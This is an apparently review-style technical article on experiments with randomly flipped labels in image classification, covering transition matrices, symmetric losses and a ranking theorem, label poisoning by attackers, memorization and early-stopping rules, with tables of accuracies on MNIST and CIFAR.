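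The experimenter then trains two identical networks, one on the flipped labels and one on the original labels, and measures the accuracy of both on the test set. The experimenter leaves the test labels unchanged so that accuracy reflects how well the networks recognize objects. The difference between the two accuracies measures the damage from the flips.

Both the flips and the network's starting parameters are random, so researchers repeat the experiment and average the results. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry averaged six runs for each noise rate in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). For a noise rate of 40%, some programs flip exactly 40% of the labels, while others flip each label independently with a probability of 40%. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, the independent method nearly always flips between 39.5% and 40.5% of the labels, so the choice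 hardly matters.

Researchers also have to decide whether to flip the validation labels, which in practice would come from the same unreliable source as the training labels. In *On Robustness of Neural Architecture Search Under Label Noise*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2020) therefore split CIFAR-10's training set into 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation and flipped labels in both parts.

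### The transition matrix

Flipping rules differ in which wrong labels they produce, and a transition matrix describes this. It has a row for each true class and a column for each recorded class. Each entry is the probability that a picture of the row's class gets the column's label, so every row sums to 1. If all labels were correct, the matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

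In symmetric flipping with c classes and noise rate η, every diagonal entry of the transition matrix is 1 − η and every other entry is η/(c − 1). With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, an image labeled "cat" keeps its label with probability 60% and gets each of the nine other labels with probability about 4.4%.

A second rule imitates human mistakes by flipping each class's labels only to one similar class. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) gives the usual list for CIFAR-10: truck becomes automobile, bird becomes airplane, deer becomes horse, cat becomes dog, and dog becomes cat. In a similar list for MNIST, 7 becomes 1 and 3 becomes 8.

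The third rule flips labels within a group of related classes. CIFAR-100's classes are divided into 20 groups of five. In the group for people, the rule can change "baby" to "boy" or "girl" but not to "bed". If a group has g classes, each of its rows has 1 − η on the diagonal, η/(g − 1) in the columns for the group's other classes, and zero elsewhere.

The table shows two rows of each matrix for an invented benchmark with six classes and η = 40%. The animals form one group and the vehicles another. The second rule flips truck labels to car but leaves car labels unchanged, as on CIFAR-10.

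| Rule | True class | cat | dog | deer | car | truck | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | cat | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Symmetric | car | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One similar class | cat | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One similar class | car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Within a group | cat | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Within a group | car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

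With asymmetric noise, the stated rate can exceed the share of labels that are wrong. On CIFAR-10, asymmetric noise affects only five of the ten classes (trucks, birds, deer, cats and dogs), so flipping 40% of the labels in those classes makes only 20% of all labels wrong, half as many as 40% symmetric noise.

Researchers also flip labels within groups of classes, in two ways. Chen and colleagues spread the flips evenly over the other four classes in a CIFAR-100 group. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) describes a common alternative, which moves every flipped label to the next class in its group. At a 60% flip rate, the even version leaves 40% of baby images labeled correctly and assigns 15% to each wrong class, so the correct label is still the most common. The alternative would give 60% of baby images the same wrong label, and a network that learned the labels faithfully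 would misclassify most baby images.

A transition matrix cannot describe every kind of label error. It has one row per class, so a blurred cat and a sharp one have the same chance of receiving each wrong label. It also has no row for pictures that belong to none of the benchmark's classes, such as the domestic ferrets in ImageNet. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls these errors open-set noise. Flipping labels cannot reproduce them, because every flipped picture still has a true class in the benchmark.

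### Two conventions for the same rate

In a ten-class dataset, "40% symmetric noise" can mean that 40% or 36% of the labels are wrong. One experimenter picks 40% of the pictures and draws each new label from the other nine classes, so all the picked labels become wrong. Another picks 40% but draws from all ten classes, so one draw in ten returns the original label and only 36% of the labels become wrong.

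Both conventions are common. Ghosh and colleagues and Chen and colleagues draw from the other classes, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, draw from all of them. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, give the conversion. If a program redraws a share p of the labels from all c classes, the share that becomes wrong is

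η = p(c − 1)/c.

The difference between the share of labels redrawn and the share made wrong shrinks as the number of classes grows. Redrawing 40% of the labels makes 20% of all labels wrong with two classes, 36% with ten, and 39.6% with a hundred.

On CIFAR-10, the choice between drawing replacement labels from all ten classes and drawing them from only the other nine matters most at high flip rates. At a nominal 80%, drawing from the other nine leaves 20% of the labels correct and gives each wrong class about 8.9%, so the correct label is 2.25 times as common as any particular wrong one. Drawing from all ten leaves 28% correct and gives each wrong class 8%, which raises the ratio to 3.5. A training method can therefore look better than a rival only because its developers drew the labels differently. In the rest of this section, η is the share of labels that the flips actually change.

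Flips also add to the errors already in the dataset. Suppose 12% of ImageNet's training labels are wrong, the same share as in its validation set, and an experimenter flips 20% of all the training labels. The flips affect right and wrong labels at the same rate, so 12% of the unflipped 80% are still wrong. That adds 9.6 points to the 20%, and almost 30% of the labels end up wrong. The comparison network, trained on the original labels, was also trained on some wrong labels, so the experiment measures only the damage from the additional errors.

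On CIFAR-10, where under 1% of the test labels are doubtful, this hardly changes the results. Other benchmarks have many more errors before any flipping. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that a colored version of MNIST contains 25% wrong labels by design.

### The ranking theorem

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's prediction fits a label. A model's risk is its expected loss over all the pictures it might be given. The clean risk uses the original labels, and the noisy risk uses the labels after flipping.

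A loss is symmetric if, for any prediction, the losses for all c possible labels add up to the same constant K. The simplest example is the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes. If a model's first guess is "dog", the loss is 0 for the label "dog" and 1 for each of the others, so with ten classes the sum is 9, whatever the guess. The risk under this loss is the error rate, or one minus the accuracy.

Now take a picture with the original label y and flip it symmetrically. With probability 1 − η, the label stays the same and the model's loss is L(y). With probability η, the label becomes one of the c − 1 others, all equally likely. Because the loss is symmetric, the losses for those other labels add up to K − L(y). The expected loss on this picture is therefore

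(1 − η) · L(y) + [η/(c − 1)] · [K − L(y)].

Collecting the terms with L(y) and averaging over all pictures gives

noisy risk = ηK/(c − 1) + [1 − ηc/(c − 1)] · clean risk.

The first term and the factor in front of the clean risk are the same for every model, and the factor is positive as long as η is below (c − 1)/c. A model with a lower clean risk therefore has a lower noisy risk, and vice versa. Ghosh and colleagues used this argument in 2017 to prove that the best model on clean labels is also the best on flipped ones. Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that flipping keeps any two models in the same order, which matters for architecture search because the search has to compare many mediocre networks.

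For accuracy, K is c − 1, and the formula becomes

noisy accuracy = η/(c − 1) + [1 − ηc/(c − 1)] · clean accuracy.

The first term appears because a flipped label sometimes matches a model's wrong guess. With ten classes, the condition requires η to be below 90%. At exactly 90%, a picture of a cat is equally likely to get any of the ten labels, so the labels carry no information and every model scores 10%. Above 90%, the correct label is the least likely one, so the order of the models reverses.

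Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, checked the formula on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise. They trained a network for about 100 passes through the data and measured its accuracy on clean and noisy labels after each pass. The formula predicts a straight-line relationship between the two accuracies, where, for example, 95% on clean labels corresponds to 61% on noisy labels. The measured points fell almost exactly on this line.

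They also tested the limit on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. One network stopped training when its accuracy on clean validation labels stopped improving, and the other when its accuracy on flipped validation labels stopped improving. The two did equally well until the noise rate reached 90%, and the second did worse above that.

In the theorem, "clean" only means "before flipping". If patterned errors in the original labels have already put two models in the wrong order, symmetric flipping preserves that order.

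### An example with two models

Suppose two models have accuracies of 95% and 94% on a benchmark with ten classes. The table shows their expected accuracies on flipped labels.

| Noise rate η | Factor | Better model | Worse model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 76.1% | 75.3% | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 57.2% | 56.7% | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 38.3% | 38.0% | 0.33 |
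| 80% | 0.11 | 19.4% | 19.3% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |

The better model is ahead at every flip rate below 90%, but its lead shrinks as the rate rises. At 60%, the lead is a third of a percentage point. An accuracy of 38% measured on 5,000 pictures, the size of the validation set Chen and colleagues used, has a standard error of about 0.7 points, twice the lead. If each model were scored on its own random sample of 5,000 pictures, the worse one would score higher more than a third of the time.

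Researchers normally score both models on the same pictures, which helps a lot because only the pictures on which the models disagree can affect the gap between their scores. Suppose the better model alone is right on 3% of the pictures and the worse model alone is right on 2%. On flipped labels, the standard error of the gap is about 0.2 points, and the better model scores higher about 94% of the time. On clean labels, it would score higher more than 99.9% of the time.

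Label flipping also makes the choice of a model from training data less precise. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, with a symmetric loss and enough pictures, the model with the lowest loss on flipped labels is nearly as accurate as the best available. Their bound on the remaining difference is the usual bound for clean labels divided by the factor in the table, so it is three times as large at a noise rate of 60%. Bounds of this kind typically shrink with the square root of the number of pictures, so restoring the same guarantee takes about nine times as many pictures.

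### Why cross-entropy lacks the property

Networks usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded class. The 0–1 loss is less suitable because a small change in the parameters rarely changes a first guess, so the loss gives the training algorithm no direction to move in. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum over all possible labels depends on the network's prediction. With ten classes, a network that gives every class a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 for each label, or 23 in total. A network that gives one class 99% and divides the remaining 1% equally among the others has a loss of almost zero for that class and 6.8 for each of the other nine, or 61 in total.

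Because the sum is larger for confident predictions, flipping raises the loss of a confident network more than that of a hesitant one. At a noise rate of 60%, an accurate network can therefore have a higher cross-entropy than one that guesses blindly. A network that assigns 99% probability to the correct class then has an expected loss of 4.1, while one that assigns 10% to every class stays at 2.3.

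The expected cross-entropy under these flips is lowest when a network assigns 40% probability to the correct class and 6.7% to every other class, matching the transition matrix. The correct class still has the highest probability, so perfect training on unlimited data would not reduce accuracy. But with a limited training set, a network can lower its training loss further by memorizing the flipped labels. Cross-entropy especially encourages this because the loss on one image grows without limit as the probability of its recorded class approaches zero.

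Mean absolute error is symmetric. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the recorded class and 0 for the rest), which comes to 2 − 2p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded class. The probabilities add up to 1, so the losses for all c labels always add up to 2c − 2, or 18 with ten classes. Some researchers leave out the factor of 2, which doesn't change the ranking.

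Robust log loss is a modified cross-entropy that Chen and colleagues used in their experiments. For a recorded class t, it is

L = log[(α + 1)/α] − log(α + p_t) + [1/(c − 1)] · Σ log(α + p_j),

where the sum runs over all the other classes j, and α is a small positive number that the experimenter chooses. The second term is cross-entropy with α added to keep it from growing without limit. The third subtracts the average of the same quantity for the other classes, so the loss depends on how far the recorded class stands out from the rest. Adding up the losses for all c labels makes the second and third terms cancel, which leaves the constant c · log[(α + 1)/α].

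The next table compares the three losses for the two networks above, with ten classes, η = 60% and α = 0.01, which Chen and colleagues used in one of their experiments. The confident network assigns 99% probability to the correct class, and the blind one assigns 10% to every class.

| Loss | Sum over all labels, confident | Sum over all labels, blind | Clean labels, confident | Clean labels, blind | Flipped labels, confident | Flipped labels, blind |
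|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.2 | 23.0 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 4.09 | 2.30 |
| Mean absolute error | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 1.21 | 1.80 |
| Robust log loss | 46.2 | 46.2 | 0.12 | 4.62 | 3.12 | 4.62 |

With both symmetric losses, the confident network stays ahead after flipping, and its lead shrinks to exactly a third, as the formula predicts.

Networks learn slowly from mean absolute error. A training picture pushes up the score of its recorded class in proportion to 1 − p under cross-entropy and to 2p(1 − p) under mean absolute error. At the start of training on 100 classes, p is around 1%, so the push is about 50 times weaker under mean absolute error. The loss resists wrong labels because pictures whose recorded class has a low probability have little influence, but at first correctly labeled pictures have equally low probabilities. On CIFAR-100 without any flips, Lemire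 Paquin and colleagues reached an accuracy of only 17% with mean absolute error, compared with 77% with cross-entropy.

Many other losses satisfy the symmetry condition. Lemire Paquin and colleagues showed that subtracting a loss's average over all labels always produces a symmetric loss. Applying this to cross-entropy with α added gives robust log loss, apart from constants. A loss can also be approximately symmetric. *rSDNet* (2026) describes one and proves that its excess risk under uniform noise is bounded, although the best model on flipped labels may differ from the best on clean labels.

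### Where the theorem stops

The formula requires the flips to be independent of the model's predictions. This holds for held-out labels but not for training labels, which shape the predictions. With ten classes and 60% noise, even a perfect model should match only 40% of the flipped labels, but a large network that trains for long enough can match nearly all of its training labels by memorizing the flips. Accuracy on the training labels then measures memorization and is useless for ranking models. The theorem also compares finished models, so it cannot be used to predict how much accuracy a network loses by training on flipped labels.

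The theorem fails when label errors follow a pattern, even on held-out labels. For example, a test set might be half cats and half dogs, with 40% of the cats labeled "dog" and all the dogs labeled correctly, so 20% of all labels are wrong. Model A classifies every cat correctly but classifies 10% of the dogs as cats. Model B classifies every dog correctly but classifies 20% of the cats as dogs.

| Model | Correct labels | 20% wrong, symmetric | 20% wrong, all cats labeled "dog" |
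|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 77% | 75% |
| B | 90% | 74% | 78% |

Model A stays ahead when the label errors are symmetric, but one-sided errors put model B ahead because its mistakes go in the same direction as the label errors. ImageNet's "tiger cat" labels can have the same effect.

Toner and Storkey proved that symmetric flipping below the limit is the only kind of noise that guarantees the right choice of model for every possible set of models and pictures. The choice went badly wrong when they trained decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, on data in which 42% of the labels had moved to a paired class. The tree depth that scored best on the noisy validation labels had a clean accuracy 18 points below that of the best depth.

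But neural networks did much better on the same data, and their accuracies on noisy and clean labels peaked at almost the same point in training. Toner and Storkey then compared stopping by noisy and by clean validation labels in 60 combinations of dataset, noise and loss, many of them with class-dependent errors. In 93% of these, stopping by the noisy labels gave accuracy at least as good as stopping by the clean ones, or within the margin of uncertainty. They had expected noisy labels to do much worse and could not fully explain the result. They compared versions of one network from a single training run, so the result is weaker evidence about choosing between different designs.

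Ghosh and colleagues proved guarantees for other kinds of noise, but under stricter conditions. For class-dependent noise, the correct label must be more common than any single wrong label in every class, the loss must be symmetric and bounded, and some available model must have a clean risk of zero. The last condition is the hardest to meet. No model can meet it on ImageNet as it stands, because the benchmark has so many multi-label images. The guarantee also covers only the best model, so noise may change the ranking of the others.

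They proved a similar result for a simple form of image-dependent noise, in which each picture has its own chance of a flip but all wrong classes are equally likely. If the best possible clean risk is above zero, their proof only bounds the damage. For example, if that risk is 5% and the noisiest pictures have a 60% chance of a wrong label, the model that does best on the noisy labels may have a clean risk of up to 15%.

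Whether such noise changes the ranking depends on which pictures have the errors. Toner and Storkey showed that the ranking stays the same if the models' mistakes are unrelated to the chance of a flip. That condition is unlikely to hold for real errors, since people and models both struggle with blurred or distant objects. Experimenters can also concentrate random flips in one part of a dataset. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* describes a test in which up to 60% of the labels in small subgroups are wrong and all other labels are unchanged. If such a subgroup made up 5% of the pictures and 60% of its labels were wrong, the overall noise rate would be only 3%.

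### Random flips and flips chosen by an attacker

Random flips are a poor guide to the damage a deliberate attacker could do with the same number of wrong labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes noise, where chance decides which examples can be corrupted, from poisoning, where an attacker picks them. In theory, with two classes, learning under malicious label noise requires no more training data than learning under random flipping. But an attacker who picks the examples may need only a modest number to make the learning procedure choose a disastrous classifier.

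El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, compared random label flips with flips chosen by an attacker on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker controls part of the training data and can see the model's parameters. In each round, the attacker calculates how every possible label change would alter the next training step, then makes the changes that push the step furthest from the direction the correct labels would give. The random version flips the same number of labels at random.

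Averaged over six runs, the chosen flips generally lowered test accuracy more than the random ones, both for a linear classifier and for a small two-layer network. The damage was measurable even when the attacker changed only a small share of the labels. For the same number of flips, the attacker usually did more harm with access to more pictures, because a larger pool contains more labels worth changing. The comparison probably overstates what an attacker could do to a fixed benchmark, since this attacker could see the model and choose new flips in every round. The models were also much smaller than those researchers normally train on CIFAR-10.

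The difference in effect between chosen and random flips is greater when the attacker wants a particular mistake. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives an example in which changing the labels of two training images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 is enough to make a linear classifier mistake a certain 0 for a 4. Two random flips among thousands of digits would almost never have this effect.

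*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports a larger case with sound recordings instead of pictures. Changing 48 training labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the total, made the classifier label about 96% of the trucks as cars. Only about 3% of the recordings were of trucks, so 48 random flips would have hit one or two of them. Surprisingly, the classifier's overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Losing nearly all the trucks should have lowered it by almost three points, unless the classifier had already been getting many of them wrong. Even a classifier that gets every truck wrong loses at most about 3 points of overall accuracy, so a researcher who watches only that number could miss the attack.

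## Training on randomly flipped labels

The accuracy a network loses by training on flipped labels depends heavily on when training stops. In one recent experiment, a small network learned MNIST with 40% of the training labels flipped. It classified 96.5% of the test digits correctly after about five passes through the training data, but only 65.9% after 200 passes. With clean labels it reached 98.6%.

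### How far accuracy falls

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Studies of label noise usually report test accuracy at the last epoch and at the best epoch, the one where test accuracy was highest. Best-epoch accuracy is idealized, because finding that epoch requires clean labels that a person with a noisy dataset doesn't have.

The MNIST figures in the table come from *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026), which trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers, for 200 epochs and averaged ten runs per noise rate. The CIFAR figures come from *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026), whose comparisons include ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, trained for 100 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy.

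| Benchmark | Noise rate | Best epoch | Last epoch | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.1 |
| MNIST | 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 11.8 |
| MNIST | 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 30.6 |
| MNIST | 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 51.8 |
| MNIST | 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 91.1% | 82.8% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 87.9% | 71.3% | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 82.5% | 59.9% | 22.6 |
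| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 67.6% | 62.9% | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 60.0% | 45.8% | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 49.9% | 26.8% | 23.1 |

The CIFAR noise rates are higher than the share of labels made wrong, if the flips follow the given formula. It draws each new label from all the classes, including the correct one, so a rate of 60% makes only 54% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong.

Best-epoch accuracy falls slowly, dropping by less than 4 points on MNIST when 60% of the labels are wrong. Last-epoch accuracy falls much faster, and on MNIST it ends close to the share of correct training labels. A program that gave each new digit the label of the most similar training digit would score about the same, because that training digit almost always belongs to the same class but has a wrong label with probability η.

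The final score can be higher on a harder benchmark. At a noise rate of 60%, the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 finishes 17 points above the perceptron on MNIST, although CIFAR-10 is much harder with clean labels. The final score depends on how completely the network has memorized the flipped labels and how much this disturbs its other predictions, and both vary with the network and the training recipe.

Baygorrea and Gomes also flipped every label on MNIST to a wrong class. The network got 0.5% of the test digits right, far below the 10% expected from guessing. It had learned to avoid the true class because no training image was labeled with it. When they instead drew every label at random from the ten classes, so that one in ten was right by chance, test accuracy was 10.1%.

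Controlled label flipping on the full ImageNet is rare, probably because each run takes so much compute. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) flips 10% of ImageNet's training labels but plots the resulting accuracies instead of listing them, so ImageNet is missing from the table.

### Two results from 2017

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained standard image networks on them. On CIFAR-10, the networks reached 100% training accuracy. Since the labels had nothing to do with the pictures, the networks could only have memorized them, and they did no better than guessing on new pictures.

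The ability of networks to fit random labels was a problem for learning theory. Under a standard result for two classes, a model's error on new data is at most its training error plus a term for the capacity of its model family and a small correction for sample size. The capacity term, called Rademacher complexity, measures how well the best model in the family can fit random labels. If a family can fit random labels perfectly, the term takes its maximum value and the bound no longer rules out any error rate. Yet the same networks classify new pictures well when trained on true labels, so something other than limited capacity must explain their accuracy.

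Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, repeated the experiment with current methods. They trained 20 convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, from different starting parameters on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures, but on new pictures they increasingly disagreed while each grew more confident. Their fitted curve implies that one of these networks needs about 12 epochs to fit 95% of the true labels and about 36 for random ones. Fitting random labels also requires a wider network as the training set grows, whereas networks of many widths can fit true labels.

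Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added randomly labeled examples to correctly labeled data and still got accurate networks. On MNIST, test accuracy stayed above 90% with 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one.

One reason both results can hold is that the correct label can be the most common one even when most labels are wrong. In the MNIST example, a digit class has one correct label for every 100 random ones, and about ten of the random ones are correct by chance. The true class therefore gets about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong class about 9.9%. In total, 89.1% of the labels are wrong, just under the 90% at which labels for ten classes stop carrying information. In the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, all ten labels were equally common among the images of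 each true class, so there was no pattern linking images to labels for the networks to find.

The second reason is that a lead of one percentage point is useful only with a lot of data. By the formula from the previous section, a noise rate of 89.1% shrinks every difference between models to about 1/101 of its clean size. Matching the guarantee from clean labels would then take about 10,000 times as many labels. If all 60,000 MNIST digits come with 100 random labels each, the 6 million labels give roughly the same guarantee as 600 clean ones. Since MNIST is easy, that may well be enough for 90% accuracy. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that more dilution requires a larger dataset.

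Results on CIFAR-100 show how much the size of the dataset matters. At a noise rate of 60%, a class of 500 images has about 200 correct labels and only about three labels from each wrong class. The correct label is by far the most common, but the ResNet-34's best-epoch accuracy was only 50%, compared with 68% at 20% noise, when each class had about 400 correct labels.

The third reason is stopping time. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a network can eventually fit every label, while Rolnick and colleagues tested how well it classifies new pictures. Baygorrea and Gomes measured both in one run of a perceptron trained with 80% of labels wrong. At around epoch 3, it classified 86% of the test digits correctly. By epoch 200, it had memorized 96% of the wrong labels and its test accuracy had fallen to 20%.

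### Patterns first, memorization later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) reported in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks first learn simple patterns that many pictures share, and only later fit the labels that don't match those patterns.

Networks probably learn the correct labels first because each training step averages the parameter changes computed from a batch of pictures. Pictures of cats with correct labels produce similar changes, because the same features lead to the answer "cat". The changes from randomly labeled cats favor nine different classes and mostly cancel out. As the network gets better at recognizing cats, the correctly labeled pictures have a small loss and barely change the parameters. The mislabeled ones then account for most of the remaining loss, and the network starts to fit them one by one.

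Baygorrea and Gomes measured the timing on MNIST. They counted a mislabeled training digit as memorized if the network predicted its wrong label. Times in the table are in epochs, averaged over ten runs.

| Noise rate | Mislabeled digits given their true class at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | 10% memorized | 50% memorized | 90% memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 |
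| 40% | 95.7% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 |
| 60% | 93.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| 80% | 82.8% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 |

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and memorization began around epochs 10 to 12. At epoch 5, the network gave the true class for most of the digits it had seen only with a wrong label. Its accuracy measured against all the training labels, including the flipped ones, was 79%, 59%, 39% and 20% at the four noise rates, almost exactly what a classifier that always gave the true class would score. Memorization was slower at higher noise rates, but the best epoch came earlier, so there was less time to learn the general pattern.

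These times come from one small network trained in one way. In further runs, Baygorrea and Gomes changed the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) and also tried Fashion-MNIST. The best epoch again came earlier at higher noise rates, and accuracy fell sharply by the end. In every variant, accuracy was 36 to 40 points lower at the last epoch than at the best one, averaged over noise rates from 20% to 80%.

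Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, looked for signs of memorization inside a ResNet-18 trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. For each picture, they computed the gradient, the change to the network's last layer that would most quickly reduce the picture's loss. They then measured the effective rank of the gradients, which is how many directions they were spread over. If the variation among the gradients were divided equally over 30 directions, the effective rank would be 30.

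The effective rank rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, peaked, and fell once the network had fitted them. The peak increased with the noise rate.

| Noise rate | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak effective rank | 28.9 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 87.9 | 97.1 |

This fits the explanation that wrong labels push in many separate directions. Bathula and Joshi removed pictures one at a time and recalculated the rank to see which ones raised it most. At a noise rate of 50%, about 95 of the top 100 had a wrong label. Hard pictures with correct labels contributed almost nothing, so the measure does not simply pick out hard pictures. However, it is of little use for deciding when to stop training, because their definition of the start of the rise depends on the peak, which is known only afterward.

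A network can memorize wrong labels and still retain what it learned before. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels flipped until it fitted every label. They then kept only the parts of the parameters that most affected the network's output across many pictures. In some layers, the reduced network still classified ordinary pictures well, lost part of its accuracy on the memorized wrong labels, and gave many mislabeled pictures their true class. The effect was clearest when they chose which parts to keep using only correctly labeled pictures, which would require knowing the errors in advance.

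### Whether memorization always does harm

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) argue in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* that large, deep networks need not stop training before they memorize anything, contrary to what the MNIST results suggest. They trained networks of different types, with roughly 1, 10 and 100 parameters per training picture, to tell cats from dogs in 5,600 CIFAR-10 pictures. They added 1,400 pictures of automobiles, each randomly labeled "cat" or "dog", so the networks could fit those labels only by memorizing them. They tracked the errors on new pictures of cats and dogs for up to 1,500 epochs.

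Small or shallow networks got worse as they memorized the randomly labeled automobiles. Large convolutional networks and ResNets had their best test accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and stopping earlier did not noticeably help. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found a similar pattern with randomly labeled cats and dogs, and when they trained with common methods for getting high accuracy.

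They also mathematically analyzed a simpler model, a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new input by comparing it with all the training inputs. For high-dimensional random inputs, the similarity measure splits into two parts. One part compares inputs by their shared features and can learn the general rule. The other part makes each training input similar only to itself, so it can store an arbitrary label without affecting predictions for any other input.

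The balance between the kernel's shared part and its self-similarity part decides whether early stopping helps. Predictions smooth heavily over the data at first and less as training continues, down to a limit set by the self-similarity part. If that part is too weak, training passes the ideal amount of smoothing, the shared part begins to fit the random labels, and test error rises. If it is too strong, accuracy improves until the end but stays below what a better balance would give. At one ratio in between, the fully trained model does better than it would have at any earlier stopping point, and better than every other kernel in the family. The analysis shows that memorization can be harmless in principle, but it doesn't explain how a deep network would arrive at the right balance.

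The ResNet-34 results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that large networks don't need early stopping. The network has about 21 million parameters, more than 400 per training picture, yet at a noise rate of 20% its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 8 points after the best epoch. The number of classes may explain part of the difference. With two classes, a random label is right half the time, so randomly relabeling 20% of the cats and dogs makes only 10% of the labels wrong. Training recipes also differ. Until we know which of these matters, checking for a late drop in accuracy is safer than assuming that a large network will avoid it.

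Becker and colleagues studied memorization on the full ImageNet with ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They gave every training picture a second label, a tag chosen at random from 100,000. They trained an extra output layer to predict these tags, which is possible only if the network's internal representation of a picture contains details specific to that picture. By the end of ordinary training, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the tags correctly.

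They then trained the rest of the network to make the extra layer fail, which reduces memorization. On the original ImageNet labels, test accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.5%. With 10% of labels flipped, the method reduced the network's accuracy on the flipped labels, kept its accuracy on correctly labeled pictures high, and substantially improved test accuracy. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small, also brought accuracy on the flipped labels close to zero.

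On CIFAR-100 without added errors, however, suppressing memorization lowered test accuracy, partly because the test set contains near-copies of training pictures, which a network can classify by memorizing. The gain on ImageNet also disappeared when Becker and colleagues trained on small fractions of it. They suggest that memorization helps when a class has few pictures, since a new picture may resemble one unusual training picture and little else. When they suppressed memorization on a version of ImageNet with very uneven classes, the network no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 pictures. Preventing a network from memorizing wrong labels can therefore also prevent it from learning rare but correctly labeled pictures.

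### Stopping early

The best epoch is useful only if someone can find it without clean labels. Baygorrea and Gomes tested several ways of finding it on MNIST. They used half of the test set as a validation set, flipped its labels at the same rate as the training labels, and measured the final accuracy on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost compared with the best epoch.

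| Stopping rule | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for all 200 epochs | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Best accuracy on 5,000 flipped validation labels | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Best accuracy on 500 flipped validation labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

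Stopping when the training loss levels off is almost as bad as not stopping early, because memorizing wrong labels keeps lowering the loss. Flipped validation labels work very well for choosing when to stop, as the ranking theorem predicts for labels the network has not trained on. By the formula, 80% noise shrinks the difference between two epochs to about a ninth, which explains why 500 labels are then too few. Toner and Storkey had also found that noisy validation labels were nearly always good enough for this purpose.

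Label Wave, a 2024 method, decides when to stop training without a validation set. After each epoch, it counts the training images whose predicted class has changed. The count falls while the network learns general patterns and rises again when it starts to memorize, so training stops at the first low point. Baygorrea and Gomes used some clean labels to choose the version in the table, which may slightly inflate its results. Another version lost 3 points at 80% noise.

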